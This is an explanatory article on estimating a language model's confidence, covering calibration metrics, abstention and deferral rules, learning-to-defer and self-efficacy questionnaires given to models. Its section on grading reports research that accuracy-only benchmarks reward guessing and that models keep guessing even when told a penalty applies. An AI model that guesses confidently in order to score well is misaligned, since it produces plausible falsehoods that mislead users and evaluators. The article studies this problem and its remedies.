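# Using a Language Model's Self-Confidence to Improve Its Answers and Its Work with People

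## What self-confidence means for a language model

A language model's self-confidence is an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed at a task, or to have answered a question correctly. The estimate is a number that some procedure extracts from the model, and it can be accurate or badly wrong. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. The word "self-confidence" comes from psychology, but here it implies nothing about feelings.

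Engineers want such a number because a system can use it to choose how to handle a question. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's automated assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with his blood pressure tablets. The system can answer, say that it does not know (abstention), or pass the question to the clinic's pharmacist (deferral). A system can also defer to another model, usually a larger and more expensive one. Answering every question would give some patients wrong advice, while deferring every question would save the pharmacist no work. A good measure of self-confidence would be high on the questions the model gets right and low on the ones it gets wrong, so the system could send the pharmacist only the doubtful cases.

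### Self-efficacy, metacognition and machine self-confidence

In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) sought to explain why some treatments for phobias help more than others. His explanation centered on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires, which he distinguished from beliefs about consequences. Someone afraid of dogs may accept that stroking a calm dog is harmless but doubt that they can bring themselves to do it, and on Bandura's account this doubt keeps them away. Self-efficacy varies in magnitude (how difficult a task the belief still covers), generality (how far it extends beyond the situation that produced it) and strength (how well it survives failure). People base it on their past performance, which is an especially powerful source, and on watching others, persuasion and the state of their own bodies.

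Bandura also criticised how researchers measured patients' expectations, and his criticism applies almost unchanged to language models. The researchers asked patients once, in general terms, how much they expected to benefit from a treatment. The replies mixed hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist, and were only weakly related to how much the patients' behaviour later changed. Bandura wanted ratings as detailed as the behaviour they were meant to predict.

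In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy both predicts how well people do and affects it, because those who believe they can cope try harder and keep going longer. The second part does not necessarily carry over to language models, since a confidence score may have no effect on the model.

The psychology of metacognition is closer to what engineers measure. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe metacognition as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. A typical experiment asks a person to make a choice and then rate how sure they are of it. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* states that, in theory, this rating corresponds to the probability that the choice was correct. Anyone can check a probability against a record of right and wrong answers, so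 this kind of confidence is much easier to apply to a machine than a belief about one's ability to cope.

Roboticists applied the idea of self-confidence to machines early. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defined machine self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, given uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution. An earlier proposal by Hutchins and colleagues had relied on human experts to specify where a given robot was likely to fail. The newer framework, FaMSeC (Factorized Machine Self-Confidence), computes the scores and splits them into five factors.

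*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains the factors with the example of a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it. A supervisor who knows little about the software has to approve or cancel each run. Outcome assessment measures how favourable the likely results of the truck's plan are, and it falls when the supervisor adds a distant stop or tightens the deadline. Solver quality measures whether the planning software can handle this road map. Model quality measures how well the software's model of the world, including how the gang moves, matches what the truck meets. Alignment quality measures how well the software has turned the supervisor's wishes into goals and penalties. Past experience draws on earlier runs by this truck or others, and can account for things the designers didn't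 anticipate, such as the gang starting to wait in ambush to save fuel.

The 2018 paper uses the example of an athlete to distinguish two of these factors. A very able athlete (high solver quality) may be so far behind that winning is nearly impossible (low outcome assessment), while a poor athlete may misjudge the chances altogether. The 2024 paper gives full calculations for only these two factors. For outcome assessment, the software simulates many runs and compares how much of the result lies above a minimum acceptable score with how much lies below. For solver quality, it compares the planner's simulated scores with those of a trusted planner. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that searched six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which searched nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner searched 25 moves ahead, and planners that searched seven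 or ten ahead were far less capable. The factors also depend on one another. In one simulation, the outcome score fell to its minimum because the planner had not finished its calculation, and a supervisor who saw only that score would have wrongly concluded that the roads were the cause.

These calculations all need an explicit model of the task: the situations the truck can be in, the moves it can make, the probability of each outcome, and the reward for each result. A language model has no such explicit model for the ibuprofen question. This difference matters most in simulation. Each simulated delivery ends in arrival or capture, so the software can count how often each happens. The clinic could also run its language model a hundred times on the ibuprofen question, but nothing in the answers would show which were correct.

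Confidence in a language model is therefore indirect, because it comes from some feature of the model's output that tends to go along with being right. Steyvers and Peters add that human confidence seems to rest on a second assessment of the thinking that led to a choice, and that language models may not make such an assessment unless prompted. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat a model's self-ratings only as signals. They test whether the ratings predict failure and leave open whether any real self-monitoring produces them.

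### A general rating, a forecast and a verdict

People use "confidence" for both narrow and broad judgments. *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student who feels sure of one answer. That feeling affects the student's estimate of how they did on the whole exam, which in turn affects how they view their academic aptitude.

The broadest level of self-confidence for a language model is a general self-rating. For example, researchers have given models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as ten items about a general sense of competence in stressful situations. Whatever such a score means, it is the same for the ibuprofen question as for a question about the clinic's opening hours, so the system cannot use it to decide which of the two to pass on.

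In-advance confidence is narrower. It is the estimated chance of success on one task, before the model attempts it. After-the-fact confidence is the estimated chance that an answer already given is right. A system with a good in-advance estimate can send a question elsewhere without first making a failed attempt. An after-the-fact estimate comes later but can draw on the attempt.

Studies of people show that confidence at one of these levels can differ from confidence at another. In *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, participants with more symptoms of anxiety and depression rated their general perceptual and memory abilities lower, but their estimates of their own performance just before and just after the tests were not significantly linked to those symptoms. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the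 past and future*, cite several lines of evidence that forecasts of success and confidence in past choices rely on different cues or mental resources.

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, compared confidence given before a task with confidence given after it. Their 26 participants each made 600 judgments about whether a higher-contrast patch was present among six striped patches, and rated their confidence before or after, for single trials or for runs of five. A participant's confidence after the fact rose and fell with their accuracy, but their confidence in advance showed no significant relation to it. Participants with higher average confidence still performed better in every condition, including the in-advance ones. Forecasts can therefore help to rank people even when they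 fail to rank one person's attempts, and a comparison of average confidence across language models is likely to have the same limitation. Forecasting may have been harder for the participants than it is for a language model, though, because they gave their forecasts before seeing the patches, whereas a model can read the question first.

Confidence in a long task can't be calculated from confidence in each step alone. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin. If both steps of a two-step task succeed when the same fair coin lands heads, 50% confidence in each step is exactly right. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the task, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. A system that books appointments or edits files over dozens of steps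 therefore needs a confidence estimate for the whole task.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good at calibration, discrimination, or both, and it can be good at one without being good at the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

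Two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 95% confidence in its seven right answers and 85% in its three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | none | 22 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 29 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
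| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| Share answered at a 90% threshold | 0% | 70% |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the success rate, when the difference is positive. Expected calibration error (ECE) looks closer. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

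$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. With bins ten points wide, Model B has a gap of 5 points on seven answers and 85 points on three, so its error is 29 points. With bins twenty points wide, all ten answers fall into one bin and the error drops to 22 points, even though the model hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best.

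AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every pair ties, while Model B scores 1 because the right answer always has higher confidence. Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a multiple-choice test where it was also overconfident.

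The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the two models in this example score nearly the same even though Model B is much more useful to the clinic. Anyone with a record of past answers can correct Model B's confidence by learning that 95% has meant right and 85% has meant wrong. Model A gives every answer the same number, so relabelling that number can't pick out its three mistakes. Calibration still matters when a person sees the number itself, because a pharmacist who sees only "85%" beside one of Model B's wrong answers has good reason to trust that answer.

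Selective answering uses discrimination to decide which questions the system should answer. The system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstains or defers on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers itself. With a threshold of 90%, Model B answers seven questions without error and leaves three for the pharmacist. With Model A, any threshold leads the system to answer either all ten questions, with three errors, or none. Choosing 90% is easy here because the results are already known. Choosing a threshold beforehand requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention or a deferral.

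### Three ways to read confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence in medical consultations. Four rely on the model's own report, ten on the probabilities of the words it produces, and 13 on the consistency of its repeated answers.

Stated confidence is the simplest to get. The prompt asks the model for an answer and a number, or for a verbal expression such as "fairly sure". This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. This combines Model A's problem with Model B's overconfidence. *Probability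 is Not Enough* (2026) suggests one reason: a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. Its alternative prompt makes the model divide 100% among several candidate answers. Verbal hedges do no better than numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found them hard to turn into reliable scores. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that a model cannot rely on its stated confidence to decide which of its own lines of reasoning to cut.

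Stated confidence can still be useful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. A single stated confidence number gave an average AUROC of 0.74 on science and engineering tasks. On humanities tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 in business to 0.57 in law, which is barely above chance.

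The wording of the question matters too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models, across 38 tasks, to rate their confidence, the effort a task had taken, their ability and four other qualities. The best single rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best rating was picked after the results were known, but effort and ability did best for most models.

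Token-probability confidence is taken from the probabilities a model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next, rather than from what the model reports about its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, one can read the probability of each option. On an open question, one can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability of "true". However, these probabilities apply to specific wordings. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them, so the model can look unsure of a fact when only the phrasing is uncertain. Long answers are also less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens, and dividing by length only partly corrects for this. Users of some closed models, including the Claude series, cannot see the underlying scores.

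Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities discriminate between right and wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite work in which stated confidence is often better calibrated, particularly for models that companies have tuned on human ratings. These findings can both be true because discrimination and calibration are different properties.

Agreement confidence is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If nine of ten answers warn against ibuprofen, agreement is 90%. Steyvers and Peters note that one theory of human confidence is similar: people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. The measure is also coarse with few samples,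 since two can yield only 50% or 100%, and each extra sample requires another full run. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* found that pooling repeated samples usually beats a single stated number. However, it also found that on a reading test where the models were mostly right, a few stray answers could make confidence too low.

Del and colleagues found that, on science and engineering tasks, agreement between sampled answers needed five samples to reach an AUROC of 0.73, roughly what a single stated confidence gave. Averaging agreement with stated confidence worked much better, evidently because the two measures pick up different mistakes. With two samples, the average reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence over eight samples and 0.76 for agreement over eight.

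## Theory: when confidence should decide who answers

### The reject rule

How confident the clinic's assistant should be before it answers depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose the clinic gives the assistant 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a loss of $L$ points for a wrong answer. If the assistant's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

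This beats the 0 points for abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer about ibuprofen does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then $L = 3$ and the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The threshold is 50% when $L = 1$ and 90% when $L = 9$.

The rule goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, who studied machines that sort an input, such as a scanned letter, into one of several classes. The machine rejects the input when the probability of the most likely class is below the threshold. Chow showed that, if the probabilities are exact, the machine's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates at different thresholds. For example, raising the threshold from 75% to 76% rejects extra cases that each have about a one in four chance of being wrong, so about a quarter of them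 would have been errors. Adding up these errors for every step from the current threshold to 100% gives the error rate. A clinic whose assistant gave exact probabilities could therefore calculate the assistant's error rate without checking its answers.

Real confidence scores are not exact. If $L = 3$ and the assistant reports 80% confidence on a group of questions but is right 60% of the time, its reported confidence implies that answering is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points per question. The true value is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so the clinic would have done better with no answer. Underconfidence also loses points. An assistant that reports 70% but is right 90% of the time stays silent and gives up 0.6 points per question. Miscalibration doesn't change the decision when reported confidence and actual accuracy are on the same side of the threshold, which is 75% here. For example, an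 assistant that reports 95% and is right 80% of the time should still answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models in effect set $L = 0$, which puts the threshold at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Some errors arise early, when a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that rarely appears in that text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

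Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. But developers choose and tune models by their scores on tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0, while a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one with the same knowledge that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may rate lower than an answer with factual errors.

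*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined most of the rest. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were prompted always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining questions rather than from weaker factual recall.

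Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence threshold $t$ into each question. The examiner tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This reverses the reject rule, since the examiner picks the threshold and derives the penalty from it. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and 90% requires 9. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for a mistake. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering then earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$.

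The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to add a stated penalty to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is harsh, and one that rarely abstains does best when it is mild. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best in every case by changing how often it abstains.

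The *Nature* version tests whether this would change a developer's choices. The researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if they judged that their two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading by accuracy, this safeguard lowered every model's score (for GPT-5, from 0.49 to 0.42). With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every score (for GPT-5, from 0.18 to 0.30). A developer who wants to top the leaderboard would therefore keep the safeguard only when grading includes the penalty.

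The incentive to guess is stronger on some questions than on others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that blind guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests, but that guessing on open questions does so only if the model has some signal better than noise. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while one at the title of an obscure dissertation earns almost nothing. Accuracy grading therefore explains invented titles less well than it explains wrong multiple-choice answers, although it gives the model no reason to abstain in either case.

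The *Nature* version acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, and that a score with only three outcomes ignores both hedged answers and the difference between harmless and dangerous mistakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) addresses the first problem by hiding the penalty from the products it tests, which look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for each mistake, which implies an 80% threshold. The test measures how cautious each product is when a customer uses it, but the products' ranking could change under a different penalty. Training has a similar limitation, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), because each fixed penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and coverage.

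A more serious problem for the remedy is that models may not act on the threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 leading models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the prompt announced a 100-point penalty for wrong answers, under which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored worse than a model that never answers would.

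Even a rise in abstention may have little to do with the threshold, as Moon (2026) showed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* with 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the instruction, some models declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. Even when Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold barely affected their choices. The main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and may not hold for the largest ones.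 They are still a good reason to have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold and withhold answers that fall below it.

### Coverage and error

This kind of gate reduces errors by reducing coverage. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) measured this tradeoff on 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV medical database. A statistical program (not a language model) assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways and gave a confidence score. Stays scoring above the threshold would go straight to the assigned pathway, and staff would review the others. The last column below shows Doku's results under the scoring rule with $L = 3$.

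| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on stays above the threshold | Points per 100 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | −161 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% | −122 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | −10 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | +4 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | +2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | +1 |

Accuracy keeps rising with the threshold, but the score is highest at 0.6. The program was right on roughly 80% of the stays with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. That is above the 75% that $L = 3$ requires, so sending those stays to staff lowers the score. Even the best threshold in the table leaves staff with 92% of the work, because the program is usually wrong, which no threshold can change. A selective system's accuracy therefore means little without its coverage.

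The theorem in Doku's title gives the condition under which a higher threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases that remain. Raising the threshold from $a$ to $b$ removes the cases with confidence between $a$ and $b$. Accuracy on the rest holds steady or rises if the removed cases were no more accurate than the rest, and falls if they were more accurate. So the condition, for every pair $a < b$, is

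$$\text{accuracy when } a \le \text{confidence} < b \;\;\le\;\; \text{accuracy when confidence} \ge b$$

Doku calls a breach of this condition an inversion zone. Suppose a model gets four of five answers right at 80% confidence and three of five right at 90%. Its accuracy over all ten is 70%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% leaves only the five answers at 90%, and accuracy drops to 60%.

Doku grants that the condition is simple and amounts to requiring that confidence means what it should. The condition is also weak. Model A in the previous section reported 70% for every answer, so it meets the condition because there are no cases at any other level to remove, yet a gate on its confidence is useless. Meeting the condition rules out harm to accuracy, but to get a benefit, the score also needs good discrimination and the threshold must suit how serious an error would be. Before deployment,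 developers can use the theorem as a check by sorting past cases by confidence and looking for groups that outperform those with higher confidence. They can then merge those groups or find a better score.

Doku's more interesting claim is that inversions occur when a system is uncertain because circumstances have changed since it saw its data, rather than because it has seen too little data. Doku compared the two cases using a program that predicts film ratings and bases its confidence on how many past ratings it has seen. For new users, the program's typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 when it withheld the least confident quarter of its predictions. When Doku trained the program on older ratings and tested it on later ones, withholding a tenth of the predictions lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, which is worse than withholding none. A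 film with thousands of old ratings gets high confidence even if tastes have changed.

Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the program still ranked its predictions in the wrong order. Doku got better results with a different confidence score, training five copies of the program and treating disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Withholding a quarter of the predictions then cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. These differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one collection of film ratings. Still, a clinic whose assistant learned from last year's drug guidance has the same kind of problem, since the assistant may be most confident about the advice that has since changed.

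### Choosing between the model and a helper

When an assistant abstains, the clinic scores 0 whatever the question was. When it defers, the result depends on who takes the case. Let $h$ be the helper's chance of being right and $c$ the cost of the helper's time, measured in the same points. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the system should defer when

$$h - c > p$$

Suppose the system loses 0.02 points for the pharmacist's time whenever it defers a question. On one question, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the pharmacist 50%, perhaps because it concerns a rare drug that the pharmacist has never dispensed. The expected score is 0.48 for deferring and 0.60 for the model's answer, so the system should let the model answer. On a second question, the model has a 90% chance of being right and the pharmacist 99%. The expected score is now 0.97 for deferring and 0.90 for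 the model's answer, so the system should defer, even though the model is much more confident than it was on the first question.

A gate that defers every question below 75% confidence assigns both questions to the wrong answerer and earns 1.38 points instead of 1.57. No other threshold would assign both correctly, because it would have to keep the question at 60% and defer the one at 90%. A threshold works only if the helper is about equally good at everything. If the pharmacist were right 95% of the time on every kind of question, the rule would reduce to deferring whenever the model's chance of being right is below 93%.

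Adding a penalty for mistakes changes how much the helper's advantage is worth. With a loss of $L$ for a wrong answer, the system should choose the helper over the model when

$$h - p > \frac{c}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$, a helper who is half a percentage point more accurate is enough to justify the 0.02 points deducted for time. Higher stakes can therefore justify asking a helper who is only slightly more accurate, but never one who is less accurate. They can also make it best not to answer. On the rare-drug question with $L = 3$, the model's answer is worth −0.6 points and the pharmacist's −1.0 before the deduction for time, so the clinic should use neither and say that it does not know.

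Following this rule requires estimating both the model's and the helper's chance of answering each question correctly. Learning-to-defer methods use records of past cases to train a router, a program that decides who gets each case. Doku recounts that Madras and colleagues presented deferral in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and AI, and that Mozannar and Sontag developed training methods in 2020 whose routing approaches the best possible as data accumulate.

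Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out the standard method. Each training record contains the case, the right answer and the answer each candidate gave, where a candidate can be a person or a model. A candidate's cost is the loss from any mistake plus the candidate's fee. The ideal router picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost given the case. This router is hard to train directly, because a tiny change in its scores can switch a case from one candidate to another and make the cost jump. The method instead minimises a smooth substitute for the cost, which pushes the router's scores towards candidates with lower costs. Montreuil and colleagues prove that as the substitute approaches its minimum, the router's actual cost approaches the lowest possible.

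A plausible substitute can lack this property. Montreuil and colleagues study a router that chooses an expert and decides whether to buy extra information for that expert, such as more details of a suspicious bank transaction. In one example, the first expert's loss is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second expert's loss is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But a natural substitute, which multiplies one loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information, gives the first expert a worse score (0.60) than the second (0.40), so the router picks the second. The 0.90 loss counts against the first expert even though nobody would use that option.

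### When a team can beat its members

A router can make a team better than its best member (complementarity) only if the members make different mistakes. Montreuil and colleagues give an example, meant to explain their estimation method, that also shows how much room for improvement there is. One expert is wrong on 20% of cases. A second is wrong on 10% of the cases that the first gets right and on 60% of those that the first gets wrong:

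$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$$

The two experts are each wrong on 20% of cases, but both are wrong on only 12% (0.2 × 0.6). A perfect router, which always picks a right answer if either expert has one, would therefore reach 88% accuracy. That limit would be 80% if the experts failed on exactly the same cases, and 96% if their mistakes were independent.

Actual routers fall short of these limits because they have to choose before anyone knows who is right. Imagine a model and a pharmacist who are each right 80% of the time on every question, with unrelated mistakes. The limit is 96%, but a router that uses only the question stays at 80%, because both are equally likely to be right. The team does better when the router can identify which questions each is better at. Suppose half the questions are about common drug interactions, where the model is right 90% of the time and the pharmacist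 70%. The other half are about patients with unusual histories, where the model is right 60% of the time and the pharmacist 80%. Each averages 75% alone, but sending the first half to the model and the second half to the pharmacist gives 85%.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make a better team. If the model's accuracy on common interactions rises from 90% to 95%, the team's accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%. If its accuracy on unusual histories rises from 60% to 75%, the model's overall accuracy improves much more, to 82.5%, but the team stays at 85% because those questions still go to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist is five points better than the model on every question, the most accurate policy is to send the pharmacist everything, and using the model can save time but not raise accuracy.

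### What the theory takes for granted

All these rules assume that confidence is informative about the cases the system will meet. Moon tested this with a gate outside the model that applied the threshold. The gate used each model's token-probability confidence in its own answer, which Moon converted into a realistic chance of being right using a set of marked answers. When the marked answers came from the test questions themselves, the gate clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. When they came from one collection of trivia questions and the test used another, the gate did worse than the instruction at 75%. A gate that worked well on one set of questions may therefore need fresh marked answers before a clinic can rely on it. Deferral also requires the router to predict how well the helper will do.

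The other assumption is that people decide as they would have without the AI. The standard method treats each expert as fixed, so it uses a pharmacist's record of answering alone to predict how the pharmacist will handle questions that the system passes on. But a pharmacist who gets only the doubtful questions, and knows that the model declined them, may take more care or become less sure, and experiments with clinicians have looked for such reactions. In the example where the model had a 90% chance of being right and the pharmacist 99%, deferring was worth 0.97 points, against 0.90 for letting the model answer. If the pharmacist's accuracy on deferred questions falls to 91%, deferring is worth only 0.89, and the clinic should let the model answer.

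## Questionnaires: asking models to rate their own ability

The rules for abstaining and deferring need a confidence estimate, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how capable it is. Psychologists have long asked people the same question, and several research groups have given language models questionnaires about self-efficacy.

### The General Self-Efficacy Scale

The General Self-Efficacy Scale has ten statements, such as "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions." Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals run from 10 to 40. Adults average 29.55, and national averages range from 20.22 in Japan to 33.19 in Costa Rica.

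Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave the scale to ten models in four conditions. In one, the model saw only the questionnaire. In the other three, it first answered three mathematics questions, answered three common-sense questions, or summarised three texts (an interview, a news story and a medical note). The models received no feedback on how well they had done. The table shows each model's total score.

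| Model | No task | Mathematics | Common sense | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

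The models averaged 23.6, about six points below the human norm. Their answers were very stable. Each model took the questionnaire three times in each condition, and 95% of the item scores were the same every time. Shuffling the order of the statements changed the total in only one of 40 combinations of model and condition.

The scores had little to do with ability. All ten models answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, yet their totals after the mathematics ranged from 18 to 31. Because accuracy was the same, these two tasks can't show whether the scale would detect a difference in ability, but they do show that something other than ability changes the scores considerably. The models' performance differed only on the summaries, where Grok 4, which had the highest self-rating, missed details in at least one of the easier, non-medical texts. Three texts are too few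 to establish whether the scores reflect ability.

Alibaba's two smaller Qwen models gave the oddest results. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the lowest possible total, when given no task and 30 after the mathematics questions. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 29 to 19 after the same questions. Both models answered every question correctly, which should have raised their self-efficacy according to Bandura's theory.

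The models' written reasons help to explain this. When given no task, Qwen3-30B wrote that "effort" does not apply to a computer program and gave every statement the lowest rating. GPT-5 interpreted effort as its capacity to work through a problem and rated itself much higher. Jackson and colleagues call this a construct mismatch: the scale assumes effort, coping and intention, so a model whose training discourages human-sounding claims gets a low score regardless of its ability.

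The statement "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough" is hard to apply to a language model. A person can decide to spend another evening on a problem. A model's closest equivalent is to write out more reasoning, which the operator's settings often limit. Another statement, about finding ways to get what one wants when someone opposes it, received 11 or 12 points out of a possible 40 from the ten models together, compared with 34 to 37 for the statement about finding several solutions. Developers train models not to override people, so a low rating here may reflect good training rather than low ability.

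Other human questionnaires have similar problems. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven scales covering personality, moral views and related traits. About 13% of the items got no valid answer even after retries. This rate was 27% for emotional stability and above 20% for conscientiousness, but below 4% for statements about dominance or causing harm, which a model can answer by stating a norm.

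### Why a stable scale can be invalid

Psychologists usually check whether a scale's items belong together with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. In its standardised form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

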